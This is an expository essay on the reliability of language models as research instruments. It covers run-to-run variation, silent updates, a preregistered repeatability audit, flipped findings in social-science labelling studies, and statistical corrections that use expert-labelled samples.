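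But the withdrawals left some questions that nobody can now settle on the same service. The data couldn't show which of the top two models was more consistent, because one had completed only three prompts and the other 22. Running more prompts would normally fix this, but the service had withdrawn both models. Sarkar had also claimed that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible, then realised that the study's own software might have cut them off after 60 seconds. The DeepSeek model was no longer available either, so Sarkar withdrew the claim without finding the cause.

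Sarkar could do much of the audit because the study had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs. Other people can use saved outputs to check an analysis, but not to repeat the measurement. Sarkar cites an earlier case in which OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003, after which Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study.

Sarkar's models were open, so anyone with the files could run them elsewhere. The results might still differ because nobody outside the company running the service can confirm which weights and settings it used. Sarkar acknowledges that an unannounced update during the study would have looked the same as ordinary variation between runs.

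### How laboratories change reagents

Hospital laboratories have a similar problem with reagents, the chemicals they mix with blood samples to measure substances such as cholesterol. A new batch of reagent may give slightly different readings from the old one. Before the old batch runs out, careful laboratories use both batches to measure the same patients' samples, which cover low, normal and high values, and compare the difference with a limit they chose in advance. If the difference exceeds the limit, they don't use the new batch until they have found the cause or corrected for it.

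The political scientist could do this whenever a company announces a new version. Suppose she has tracked the press since January and the company will retire her model at the end of June. She labels the June articles with both versions, and the old one classifies 40% of them as critical and the new one 46%. If July's figure is 47%, she knows most of the apparent rise since June came from the change of model. She should also run both versions on the hand-coded articles and calculate new error rates, because the six-point gap may not be the same in a month with more sarcasm or election coverage.

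Laboratories can make this comparison because they can see from the batch number that the reagent has changed, and because they still have some of the old batch. After a silent update, the user has no warning and no access to the old version. Her best substitute is a stored set of articles with the old version's labels. She can run the new version on them, but she can't get the old version's labels for new articles.

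### What companies would have to disclose

To know that a model has not changed, a researcher first needs a public, dated log of every change that could affect its answers, including changes to software, numerical precision, hidden instructions, filters and routing. In July 2023, the programmer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes (Willison, 2023). A year later, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies they tested disclosed any cost-saving measure that altered a model's output. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private, such as how a new filter prevents misuse, but they can still publish the date of each change, which is mainly what a researcher needs in order to recalibrate.

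A log doesn't show which server handled a particular request. To identify it, each answer would need a code for the full configuration that produced it, not just the model name. OpenAI's system fingerprint is meant to serve this purpose. After a fault like Anthropic's, the company could publish the codes of the affected servers, and the political scientist could relabel those 160 articles instead of all 1,000.

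Companies would also have to keep the old version running alongside the new one for a stated period. For research, that period should be long enough to finish a study and compare the versions. Sarkar's service withdrew its first group of models five days after the measurements ended.

Outsiders also need a way to check what a company says, since the company may not know about a fault. If the company returned token probabilities, checking would take little effort. A deterministic mode would make it even simpler, because any difference from a stored set of answers would show that something in the system had changed. Cryptography can in principle prove that a particular model produced an answer, but according to Chauvin and colleagues, one method takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Faster methods exist, though they need the company's cooperation.

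All this would let a researcher know whether her model had changed while she was using it. For someone to repeat the study in five years, the company would also have to publish the weights or, as Michaelov and colleagues ask, keep the old version available.

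## An audit that held language models to instrument standards

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested language models much as a laboratory tests a new balance, against pass marks they had written down in advance. They originally wanted to know whether a model that reads the first few steps of an arithmetic solution can predict whether the final answer will be right. To study that, they first had to show that the model's judgements were repeatable.

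They preregistered this check, which means they committed to the procedure and the pass marks before collecting the data, so that they could not choose a standard to fit their results. The model failed the check both times they ran it, so in September 2026 they released a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) about the failure instead of the study they had planned.

### Swapping the letters

In the main version of the task, GPT-4o mini wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. Each problem had one exact answer, so a program could mark the solutions. A second model, Qwen3.7-plus, then read the problem and the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the steps in one solution. It had to reply with a single letter, such as A if the final answer would be correct and B if it would be wrong. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and used the probabilities of the two letters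 to give each solution a reading between 0 and 1. They then ranked the four solutions to each problem by their readings.

The audit compared rankings with their repeats using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The median correlation had to be at least 0.90.

In an early version, they swapped the meanings of the letters for the repeat. The median correlation was −0.63, so the swap tended to reverse the ranking. The model tended to favour one letter when the solution was correct and the other when it was incorrect. A constant preference would have shifted every score by the same amount and left the ranking unchanged, but this preference varied between solutions, so it changed the order.

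Zhu and Zhang's remedy was to ask every question twice, once with A meaning "correct" and once with B meaning "correct", and average the two readings as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a solution gets 0.80 the first time and 0.60 the second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and their average is 0.90, which converts back to 0.71. A simple preference for A on this solution raises the first log-odds and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. A preference for B on another solution cancels in the same way. The political scientist could do the same if her prompt used letters for "critical" and "not critical".

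### Differences too small to detect

The corrected version passed four of its five stability checks. When the researchers repeated a tenth of the readings, the median change was 0.0067, within the 0.03 they allowed. But it failed on rankings, where the median correlation was 0.400 and 29 of the 31 usable groups of solutions fell short of 0.90.

The pass mark was stricter than it looks. With four solutions and no ties, swapping two adjacent solutions lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so only an identical ranking scores above 0.90. To pass, the model had to reproduce roughly half the rankings exactly.

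The rankings could change while the readings stayed steady because many of the solutions had almost the same reading. A tool's detection limit is the smallest difference it can reliably distinguish from zero, which depends on the noise floor. Chemists often estimate this limit by measuring a blank sample many times, and they count a substance as detected only if its reading is at least about three standard deviations above the average blank. A tool can display differences much smaller than its detection limit. If repeated readings of one crystal vary by 0.001 g, a balance that displays mass to the nearest 0.0001 g will rank two crystals of nearly equal mass differently from one weighing to the next.

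Zhu and Zhang found the smallest gap between neighbouring readings within each group of four solutions. The median of these gaps was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 20 million times smaller than the typical change when a reading was repeated. In 12 of the 32 groups, at least two solutions were exactly tied.

The choice of problems caused much of this. GPT-4o mini got 78% of the solutions right, and only 13 of the 80 problems had both right and wrong solutions. For each of the other 67, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so they had no correct order. The rankings were most repeatable when the model was given half the steps, with a median correlation of 0.77. After a quarter of the steps, the solutions had hardly begun to differ. With all the steps, the model gave a nearly certain verdict on every solution, and those with the same verdict were again almost tied.

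In a later test, the researchers planted errors of known size. They gave the model one correct solution and nine with a slip in the arithmetic, and asked it to rank all ten. Over 3,060 comparisons, the model ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one about 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the slip changed the answer by less than a thousandth, the rate was still 76%. The detection limit for these slips was therefore below the smallest range in the main analysis.

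For four of the five kinds of slip, larger errors were no easier for the model to spot than smaller ones. The success rate across all kinds did rise to 98.6% for answers that were off by 10% to 100% of the correct value, but different kinds of slip tended to produce errors of different sizes. For the largest off-by-one errors, the model preferred the correct solution in only 12 of 36 comparisons. It could usually tell correct answers from wrong ones, but its rankings didn't show how wrong an answer was. Similarly, a model that can separate critical articles from uncritical ones could still fail to measure how critical they are when a researcher asks it to rate criticism from 0 to 100.

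### One set of replays, three scores

In their second attempt, Zhu and Zhang had the model rank ten solutions directly. They sent 100 ranking requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same requests again. They required 99% of the rankings to match in full, but 78% did.

The result sounds quite different with other measures of agreement:

| Measure | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All ten solutions in the same order | 78 of 100 rankings | 78% |
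| Same solution in first place | 95 of 100 rankings | 95% |
| Same order within each pair of solutions | 4,436 of 4,500 pairs | 98.6% |

Each ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, so 100 rankings contain 4,500. If the solutions in sixth and seventh place swap, the full ranking no longer matches, but first place is unchanged and 44 of the 45 pairs keep their order. Half of the 22 mismatched rankings differed by a single swap of this kind.

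Someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could have described the model as almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out such a choice in advance, and they reported a failure. They advise researchers to pick the measure that fits their claim. A researcher who uses only the winner should check that first place repeats, and one who publishes the whole ranking should check that all of it does. Even the most lenient of the three measures falls just short of 99% here.

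The service answered all 100 requests in the correct format, cryptographic hashes confirmed that the requests hadn't changed, and the model name was the same both times. A careful researcher who checked only these technical records would have concluded that the replay had gone perfectly.

### The same afternoon and other companies

Zhu and Zhang first called the changed rankings "overnight drift", which implied that the company had altered something between the two days. To test this, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement between two runs was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% on different days. The original 78% was well within the range for runs on the same day. In metrology's terms, the model failed on repeatability, and the extra day added no measurable disagreement.

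They repeated the test on five more days and got 81.5% and 81.0%. Median agreement ranged from 78.0% on the worst day to 82.5% on the two best, and nothing the researchers had recorded would have let them identify the worst day in advance.

Had they compared just one run from each day, they might have mistaken this ordinary variation for a silent update.

They then sent the requests to models from four companies, again five times a day on two days. They recorded the system fingerprint, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced each answer.

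| Model | Median same-day agreement | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | One value throughout |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 77.5% | None |
| Mistral Small | 74.0% | None |

For every model, agreement between days was almost the same as agreement within a day. The table does not show which model ranks solutions best, and a repeatable reply can still be useless. DeepSeek's model, for example, gave one request the same badly formatted reply in all ten runs.

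The fingerprints didn't help predict which answers would match. Two GPT-4.1 answers agreed 85.4% of the time when they had the same fingerprint and 88.4% when they had different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint, which contained details such as the software build and the date, never changed, but about one in eight rankings still changed.

Zhu and Zhang also found that the companies' documentation was unreliable. One model exceeded a supposedly strict limit on reply length by a factor of 39, and another service rejected a temperature of 0. In a run they later discarded, their own mistake kept a setting meant to turn off the model's reasoning from reaching the service, and all 100 replies were unusable. They recommend testing each important setting by sending it to the service and checking what it returns.

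### Three levels of model identity

Zhu and Zhang propose that every study report how exactly it identified its model, on a scale of three levels:

| Level | What the researcher can identify | What she can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the model's name | How the service behaved during the study |
| L1 | A fixed version offered by the company | The weights stayed the same, but answers may still vary |
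| L2 | Stored weights on a known type of machine, with recorded software and batch-invariant kernels | Answers repeat much more closely, if she has tested this under realistic load |

Using a dated version of a hosted model (L1) does not guarantee consistent results, though many careful researchers assume that it is enough. The GPT-4.1 service returned the same dated name with every answer, yet 15% of the rankings changed between typical runs on the same day. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Zhu and Zhang cite, the weights behind a model's identifier are fixed, but server changes can cause minor differences in behaviour.

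To test L2, they ran an open-weight model on their own server in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With nothing else running, 1.28% of rankings differed between runs. When eight other streams of requests kept the server busy, 10.75% differed, 8.4 times the idle rate.

These figures leave out badly formed replies, which the preregistered rule counted as disagreements. Under that rule, agreement was 92.8% on the quiet server and 83.0% on the busy one, so disagreement was only about 2.4 times as high under load. By either count, load made the rankings less repeatable, which batch-invariant kernels are supposed to prevent.

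This conflicts with the results of Qin's group, who found no mismatches for Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM's mode. The hardware might explain the difference. Zhu and Zhang used an early version of vLLM, 0.11.0, on an RTX 4090-class graphics card. According to vLLM's documentation for a later version, the mode still required a card with a compute capability of at least 9.0 (NVIDIA's number for a generation of chips). NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists the RTX 4090 at 8.9.

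*Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by a developer who writes as monishver11, describes the same mode failing on the L4, another card with a capability of 8.9. Two steps in the calculation bypassed the batch-invariant kernels, and the resulting tiny differences were enough to reverse near-ties. Something similar may have happened on Zhu and Zhang's server, but that is a guess. Their result is good evidence that turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, and weaker evidence about what the mode can do on supported hardware.

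It also doesn't show why the hosted models varied. Zhu and Zhang found that load on their own server produced about as much disagreement as they saw on the commercial services, so load could be the cause there too, but they say they can't tell from outside.

### What repetition can repair

Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging several readings, the usual remedy for a noisy tool, on the four-solution task. They replaced each probability with the share of "correct" verdicts among separate answers. With 8 answers per reading, the typical correlation between rankings was 0.33. With 500 answers, which would have taken 748,000 calls, it was 0.57. The correlation never reached 0.90 in 500 simulations of the larger design.

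Averaging reduces the noise, but it can't increase the difference between two solutions, so it can't separate solutions that are exactly tied. For a probability near 0.5, the standard error of a share is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of answers. To reduce it to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the median smallest gap, a researcher would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ answers for each solution.

Another simulation had a much better outcome. It used rankings of ten solutions, and about 80% of the rankings repeated exactly. The researchers combined several rankings by a Borda count, which gives each solution points for its place in every ranking and orders the solutions by their totals. They compared two combined rankings, each made from a separate set of runs. The two matched exactly 94% of the time when each combined three rankings, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. A researcher could therefore meet the 99%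 requirement with between five and nine times as many runs.

The two simulations are consistent with each other. In the ten-solution task, most runs gave the same order and the rest typically differed from it by a swap or two, so the combined ranking tends to match the usual order. In the four-solution task, many groups had no usual order.

The more hopeful result depends on treating the variation as random swaps between neighbours. If a model ranks two solutions in either order equally often, combining nine rankings will produce a winner, but another nine may well produce a different one. The researcher also has to set the number of runs in advance. If she keeps adding runs until two combined rankings match, the match is very weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

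*The Coin Flip Judge?*, which ran each question 50 times, found that extra runs improved reliability only slightly after about the first 20. Extra runs also don't correct a consistent mistake, such as the preference for large off-by-one errors.

### How much weight the audit can bear

This audit's results give considerable support to people who reject language models as instruments. The same request gave different rankings on the same afternoon, on all four companies' services, and nothing in the records explained why. Defenders of the noisy-instrument view can reply that the researchers measured the size of the variation, found it fairly steady from day to day, and calculated how many runs would reduce it to an acceptable level.

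The audit is a single preprint about simple arithmetic, and the detailed diagnosis of its failures comes from one model, Qwen3.7-plus. The two original attempts involved 52,988 requests, but the decisive results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 replayed requests. The second attempt was not fully preregistered, because the researchers set part of its calibration stage after seeing two early results. They disclose this, and they had set the 99% requirement before the replay began.

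They also say that their choice of problems created a worst case, because any ranking is fragile when nearly all the solutions deserve the same verdict. A single near-tie can spoil a ranking of ten. The political scientist's labels are less fragile in this respect, since a near-tie changes the label of only one of the 1,000 articles.

Another problem is that Zhu and Zhang set the thresholds at 0.90 and 99% without first measuring what such a model could achieve. A pilot of about a thousand calls would have shown that it could reach neither. The pilot that eventually showed this cost about three yuan, well under a dollar.

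They conclude that a threshold set in this way "tests nothing", which goes a little too far. If a study needed 99% agreement, a result of 80% would be a good reason to stop, whether or not any other model could do better. But the planned study was about whether a model could recognise a correct solution partway through, and it isn't obvious why that required ten solutions in exactly the same order.

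### A fairer replication

A fairer test would use material that differs by more than the noise. The arithmetic test would use problems that the solving model gets right about half the time, so that most sets contain both right and wrong solutions. The newspaper study would use articles that experts have already coded, and would analyse clear and borderline cases separately. The researchers would run a pilot to find the noise floor and exclude, by a rule fixed in advance, any pairs too close for the model to separate.

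They would then choose the threshold by simulation. Zhu and Zhang suggest one that a sound instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. The threshold has to be final before the main data come in, which is easy to get wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues added several rules to their own plan about seventy minutes after saving the first judge's full results. They disclose this and don't count those rules as preregistered.

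The replication should also include several wordings of the prompt, each sent twice. Zhu and Zhang replayed their requests with the text unchanged, so they couldn't see how much variation rewording would add.

One open-weight model should run both through a hosting company and on the researchers' own server, at quiet and busy times, so that any difference in repeatability couldn't come from the model. vLLM now supports its batch-invariant mode on GPUs with a compute capability of 8.0 or higher, including the RTX 4090, but the researchers would still need to check that the mode was working.

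Finally, trained people should do the same task twice, some weeks apart. Zhu and Zhang compared the models with a numerical threshold, and nobody knows whether a person would have met it. If experienced coders put the same ten articles in the same order only 60 times out of 100, a threshold of 99 would rule them out too.

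## How often the variation changes research findings, and what correction repairs

A political scientist can tolerate some unstable labels if her conclusion stays the same. Whether it does depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on which ones are wrong.

Suppose a researcher uses a model to compare 500 tabloid articles with 500 broadsheet articles, and 30% of the tabloid articles and 20% of the broadsheet articles are actually critical of the government. The model correctly flags 85% of the critical articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 29%, of the tabloid articles and 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 21%, of the broadsheet articles. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but she still correctly concludes that the tabloids are more critical.

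Another version of the model misclassifies gloomy economic reports as critical. Only the broadsheets print many such reports, so the model wrongly flags 15% of uncritical broadsheet articles but still 5% of uncritical tabloid articles. It now labels 29% of the articles in each group as critical, so the finding disappears, although the model's accuracy has fallen only from 92.5% to 88.5%.

A version that mislabelled 15% of the articles in both groups would be less accurate still, at 85%, but it would give 36% and 29%, so her finding would hold. Equal error rates shrink a difference between groups, but unequal ones can hide it, reverse it or create one that doesn't exist. For example, if 20% of the articles in each group were critical, the version that makes more errors on broadsheets would give 21% for the tabloids and 29% for the broadsheets.

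Rerunning the same model usually does less harm. If a rerun changes 70 of the 1,000 labels at random, the gap between the groups typically moves by about 1.7 points, which wouldn't hide an eight-point gap. But with this many articles, a gap has to be a little over five points to be statistically significant, so a rerun could easily change whether a six-point gap qualifies.

### A test on 2,361 hypotheses

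Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. To test each of 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the models' labels.

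A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. GPT-4o did best, producing a false difference in 26% of the cases without a real one, missing 32% of the real differences and reversing 4%. Its overall error rate was 31%, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels chosen at random.

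Accurate labelling didn't guarantee correct conclusions. Some set-ups scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of labelling accuracy and still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models that classified political ideology.

A dishonest researcher could get wrong results much more often by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a researcher could still invent a difference in about 70% of cases and hide one in 68%.

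These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Seven models with five prompts each make 35 attempts, and 35 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm 83% of the time. The attempts here weren't independent, because they all used the same texts. Either way, a reader of the published paper would see one attempt with a reasonable prompt and wouldn't know about the other 34.

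The 31% does not estimate how many published findings are false. The test treats the 5% significance threshold as a sharp line, so a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive almost 70% of the time. Even 1,000 human labels, used without any model, led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, because they covered only part of each dataset. The study ran every model at temperature 0 and compared models and prompts, not repeated runs. Its strongest models are now old, though it excluded texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier.

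### Ten set-ups with the wrong sign

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found a more extreme case, in which the sign of a regression coefficient reversed. One of their three datasets contains tweets by American legislators, which people had labelled civil or uncivil. A regression on the human labels gave a negative coefficient for Republicans, meaning that their tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats' after accounting for chamber and gender. With labels from generative models, the coefficient was positive in all ten set-ups and statistically significant in eight.

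Checking the result with several models would have made a researcher more confident in the wrong answer, because the models agreed partly by making the same mistakes. When any two of the five best set-ups were compared, both mislabelled an average of 52% of the tweets that at least one of them mislabelled. That figure would have been 13% if their errors had been unrelated. RoBERTa, a small encoder trained on the hand-labelled tweets, made different mistakes, and its result closely matched the human one.

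The results on the other datasets were less alarming. In a study of whether articles conveyed a political threat, GPT-5.5 with worked examples closely matched the human estimate of the trend over time, while some other models overstated or understated it. In a study of attack advertisements, the best models came close to the human estimate. Three datasets are too few to show how often an estimate's sign flips, particularly since Timoneda and Vallejo Vera chose the first two as cases where models' performance varied widely.

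A 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave the same labelling tasks to the same models repeatedly over several months. The labels varied enough to affect estimates based on them and the statistical significance of those estimates. The hosted models varied more than a pool of crowd workers, but a locally installed Llama model varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that several pools might also have disagreed with one another.

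### Rerunning published software studies

Researchers can also test whether findings last by repeating published studies. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. OpenAI's models appeared in 69 of them, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of the 18 ran. The researchers repeated each of the five studies, in whole or in part, up to 30 times and checked whether the published numbers fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

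The largest discrepancy was in a study of translating programs between programming languages. The original paper reported that 79.9% of GPT-4's translations from Python worked. In the reruns, between 45.6% and 55.3% worked, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper hadn't named the exact version of GPT-4, and Angermeir and colleagues had to rebuild the software environment themselves, so the cause could be a different model version or a different set-up.

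Another study's main conclusion partly changed. The study had proposed adding certain information to prompts that asked for code summaries. In the reruns, this still helped slightly with Java, but it made the summaries of Python and PHP code worse.

The other failure, in a study of search patterns, was less serious because the overall trends were the same, although most of the published numbers fell outside the new range. If a model gives nearly the same score every time, the range is so narrow that a trivial difference counts as a failure. In one of the partly reproduced studies, a published score of 0.857 failed because the lowest new score was 0.862. In the other, one measure varied so widely between runs, from 50% to 82%, that finding the published figure of 75.2% within the range confirmed little.

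For most of the 85 papers, nobody could check whether the results would hold. Thirty-five came without code or data, and another 15 had packages too incomplete to use. Missing files and faulty code are old problems in software research. The only obstacle specific to commercial language models was that companies had retired some of them, which affected at least four of the 18 papers that had looked usable. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, found similar gaps in code and version records.

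### Results that held

Some results barely change between runs. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ran three commercial models three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Scores for answering questions and for reasoning had standard deviations below one percentage point, and the share of trading programs that ran varied by less than 2.6 points. On that last task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B by more than 50 points, so variation between runs could not realistically reverse their order, though it could reverse the order of two models a point apart. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs of the advertising task.

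Consistency depends on the model and the task. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested five models on financial work, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature 0, two small models gave consistent output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. Database queries stayed stable even at temperature 0.2, but answers based on retrieved documents often changed. With only 16 runs, a model whose outputs all matched could still have a true consistency rate of about 80%.

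An older study, *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024), found high agreement between repeated runs of the same model for both GPT-4 and PaLM 2, though neither reproduced its labels exactly. Changing the prompt reduced agreement more than rerunning it did, which is consistent with the experiments on rewording.

Variation does less damage when researchers test what the model produces. In choice modelling, researchers write equations for how people weigh factors such as price and travel time. Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, asked language models to suggest such equations, then estimated each one on real data and checked whether the results made sense.

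None of this contradicts Baumann and colleagues, because repeated runs can't reveal mistakes that a model makes every time.

### Correcting the labels with a random sample

Suppose experts check a random fifth of the articles, 100 from each group. The version that is less accurate on broadsheets flags 29 of the 100 broadsheet articles, but the experts call only 20 critical, so its rate is nine points too high. It also flags 29 of the 100 tabloid articles, but the experts call 30 critical, so its rate is one point too low. Subtracting nine points from 29% gives 20% for the broadsheets, and adding one gives 30% for the tabloids, so the results again show that tabloid articles are more often critical. A real sample would rarely match the true rates this closely, but the correction would be right on average.

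She has to let the correction differ between the groups. If she pooled all 200 checked articles, she would find the model's rate four points too high and correct both groups to 25%, which would leave the gap at zero.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extended this idea to regression. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives every article a corrected score. In its simplest form, with 1 for "critical" and 0 for "not critical", the score is

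corrected score = model's label + (R/π) × (expert's label − model's label)

Here R is 1 if an expert checked the article and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance of an article being checked, one in five in this example. An unchecked article keeps the model's label. If the model labelled a checked article "critical" and the expert disagrees, the score is 1 + 5 × (0 − 1), or −4. A score of −4 has no meaning for a single article, but each checked article represents five articles, so the averages come out right. The researcher then runs her regression on the corrected scores. The full method replaces the model's label in the formula with a prediction of the expert's label, based on the model's label and other facts about the article.

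Egami and colleagues proved that, with large enough samples, the corrected estimate approaches the one a researcher would get if experts labelled every article, and 95% confidence intervals contain that value about 95% of the time. This holds however biased the model is, provided the researcher knows each article's chance of being checked by an expert and no article's chance is zero. Without correction, the 95% intervals in one of their simulations contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though the labels were 90% accurate.

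Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closely related. To estimate a simple average, it also takes the model's average over all the texts and corrects it by the average error in the human-labelled sample.

### What the correction costs

Corrected estimates have wider confidence intervals, because the researcher knows the model's errors only from the articles that experts checked. For the newspaper example, the intervals would be roughly as follows:

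| Labels used | Expected gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version that struggles with broadsheets, uncorrected | 0 points | ± 5.6 |
| 200 expert labels alone | 10 points | ± 11.9 |
| Version that struggles with broadsheets, corrected | 10 points | ± 9.8 |
| More accurate version, corrected | 10 points | ± 8.6 |
| Expert labels for all 1,000 articles | 10 points | ± 5.3 |

The uncorrected labels give one of the narrowest intervals, but it is centered on the wrong answer. With the corrected labels from the same version, she would fail to find a significant gap about half the time. The more accurate version's labels are worth having because they make the estimate about as precise as 380 expert labels would, though that is far fewer than the 1,000 labels she might think she has.

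A poor model can make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone would. In the simple form of the correction, the model's labels help only if its errors vary less than the experts' labels do. For example, if 20% of the articles in a group are critical and the model makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, it must mislabel fewer than about 16% of the articles to improve the estimate.

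For the legislators' tweets, correction brought every set-up's estimate to within about 0.02 of the human benchmark, even for a set-up that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. But the intervals were wide. With human labels for a tenth of the tweets, those labels alone gave an interval 25 percentage points wide. Adding labels from the best generative set-up widened it to 30 points, and adding labels from the worst widened it to 46. Combining three open-weight models did about as well as the human labels alone. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera got their narrowest valid intervals by training RoBERTa on more human labels and then correcting its output.

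Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels and found a similar trade-off. When there was no real difference, mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives in at least 30% of cases. One correction method lowered that rate to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But correction also raised the share of real differences that were missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixtures. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model.

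The correction also assumes that the experts are right. If they overlook a tenth of the critical tabloid articles, the corrected tabloid rate will approach 27% instead of 30%, however many articles they check. She should have at least two people code each checked article independently and settle their disagreements by a written rule. She must also choose the articles to check at random. If she picks the most recent ones because they are easiest to find, the method's guarantees no longer hold.

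Correction magnifies the variation between runs because each checked article counts for five. If a rerun changes 70 labels at random, the corrected gap typically moves by about 3.3 points, compared with 1.7 before correction. The wider interval accounts for this movement, and the researcher can reduce it by averaging several runs before correcting them. But the interval does not account for selection, such as trying twenty prompts and publishing the corrected result she likes best. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried.

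### If the model changes midway

The correction still works if the model changes halfway through the 1,000 articles, as long as the experts check a random sample of the whole set. The proof by Egami and colleagues holds for any pattern of errors, including a mixture of errors from two versions.

The correction fails if the experts checked only labels from before the change. Suppose they assessed the more accurate version in a pilot study and found that its rate was one point too low for tabloids and one point too high for broadsheets. She then labels the 1,000 articles with the version that is less accurate on broadsheets, and gets 29% for both groups. The old correction changes these rates to 30% for tabloids and 28% for broadsheets, so a real gap of ten points looks like a gap of two, and the calculation gives no sign of the error.

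The proof also doesn't cover texts that have no chance of being checked because they aren't available yet, such as next year's newspapers. A study that adds articles every month therefore needs new expert labels every month, or at least whenever the model or the kind of article might have changed.

### What would settle how common the damage is

Nobody has measured how often published conclusions would change. Angermeir and colleagues could run only five studies, and these may not be typical. More than half of Baumann and colleagues' hypotheses came from splitting texts by whether they contained a certain keyword, not from differences recorded in the original studies' data. Sarkar's audit found that one of seven claims remained strongly supported, but it covered a single study.

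A better estimate would come from a random sample of published papers that used a model's labels as data. An independent team would rerun each study's original prompt several times, try several equivalent wordings chosen in advance, and then switch to another model. They would also have a new group of people label the same texts, because conclusions based on human labels sometimes change too. For each kind of change, they would report how far the papers' main estimates moved and how often the papers' conclusions no longer held.

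If the conclusions of ten out of 100 papers changed, the true rate would probably lie between about 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to distinguish an occasional problem from one that affects a third of studies. If reruns changed no more conclusions than new human coders did, run-to-run variation would be a minor problem for this kind of research. If rewording the prompt or switching models changed many more conclusions than new coders did, journals would have good reason to require human labels from every such study.

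In some of the studies, experts would label every text. The team could then draw many random samples from those labels, use each sample to correct the model's output, and count how often the corrected 95% confidence interval contained the result from all the expert labels. This should happen about 95% of the time. A much lower share would mean that the samples were too small or that someone had applied the method wrongly, since the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being accurate.
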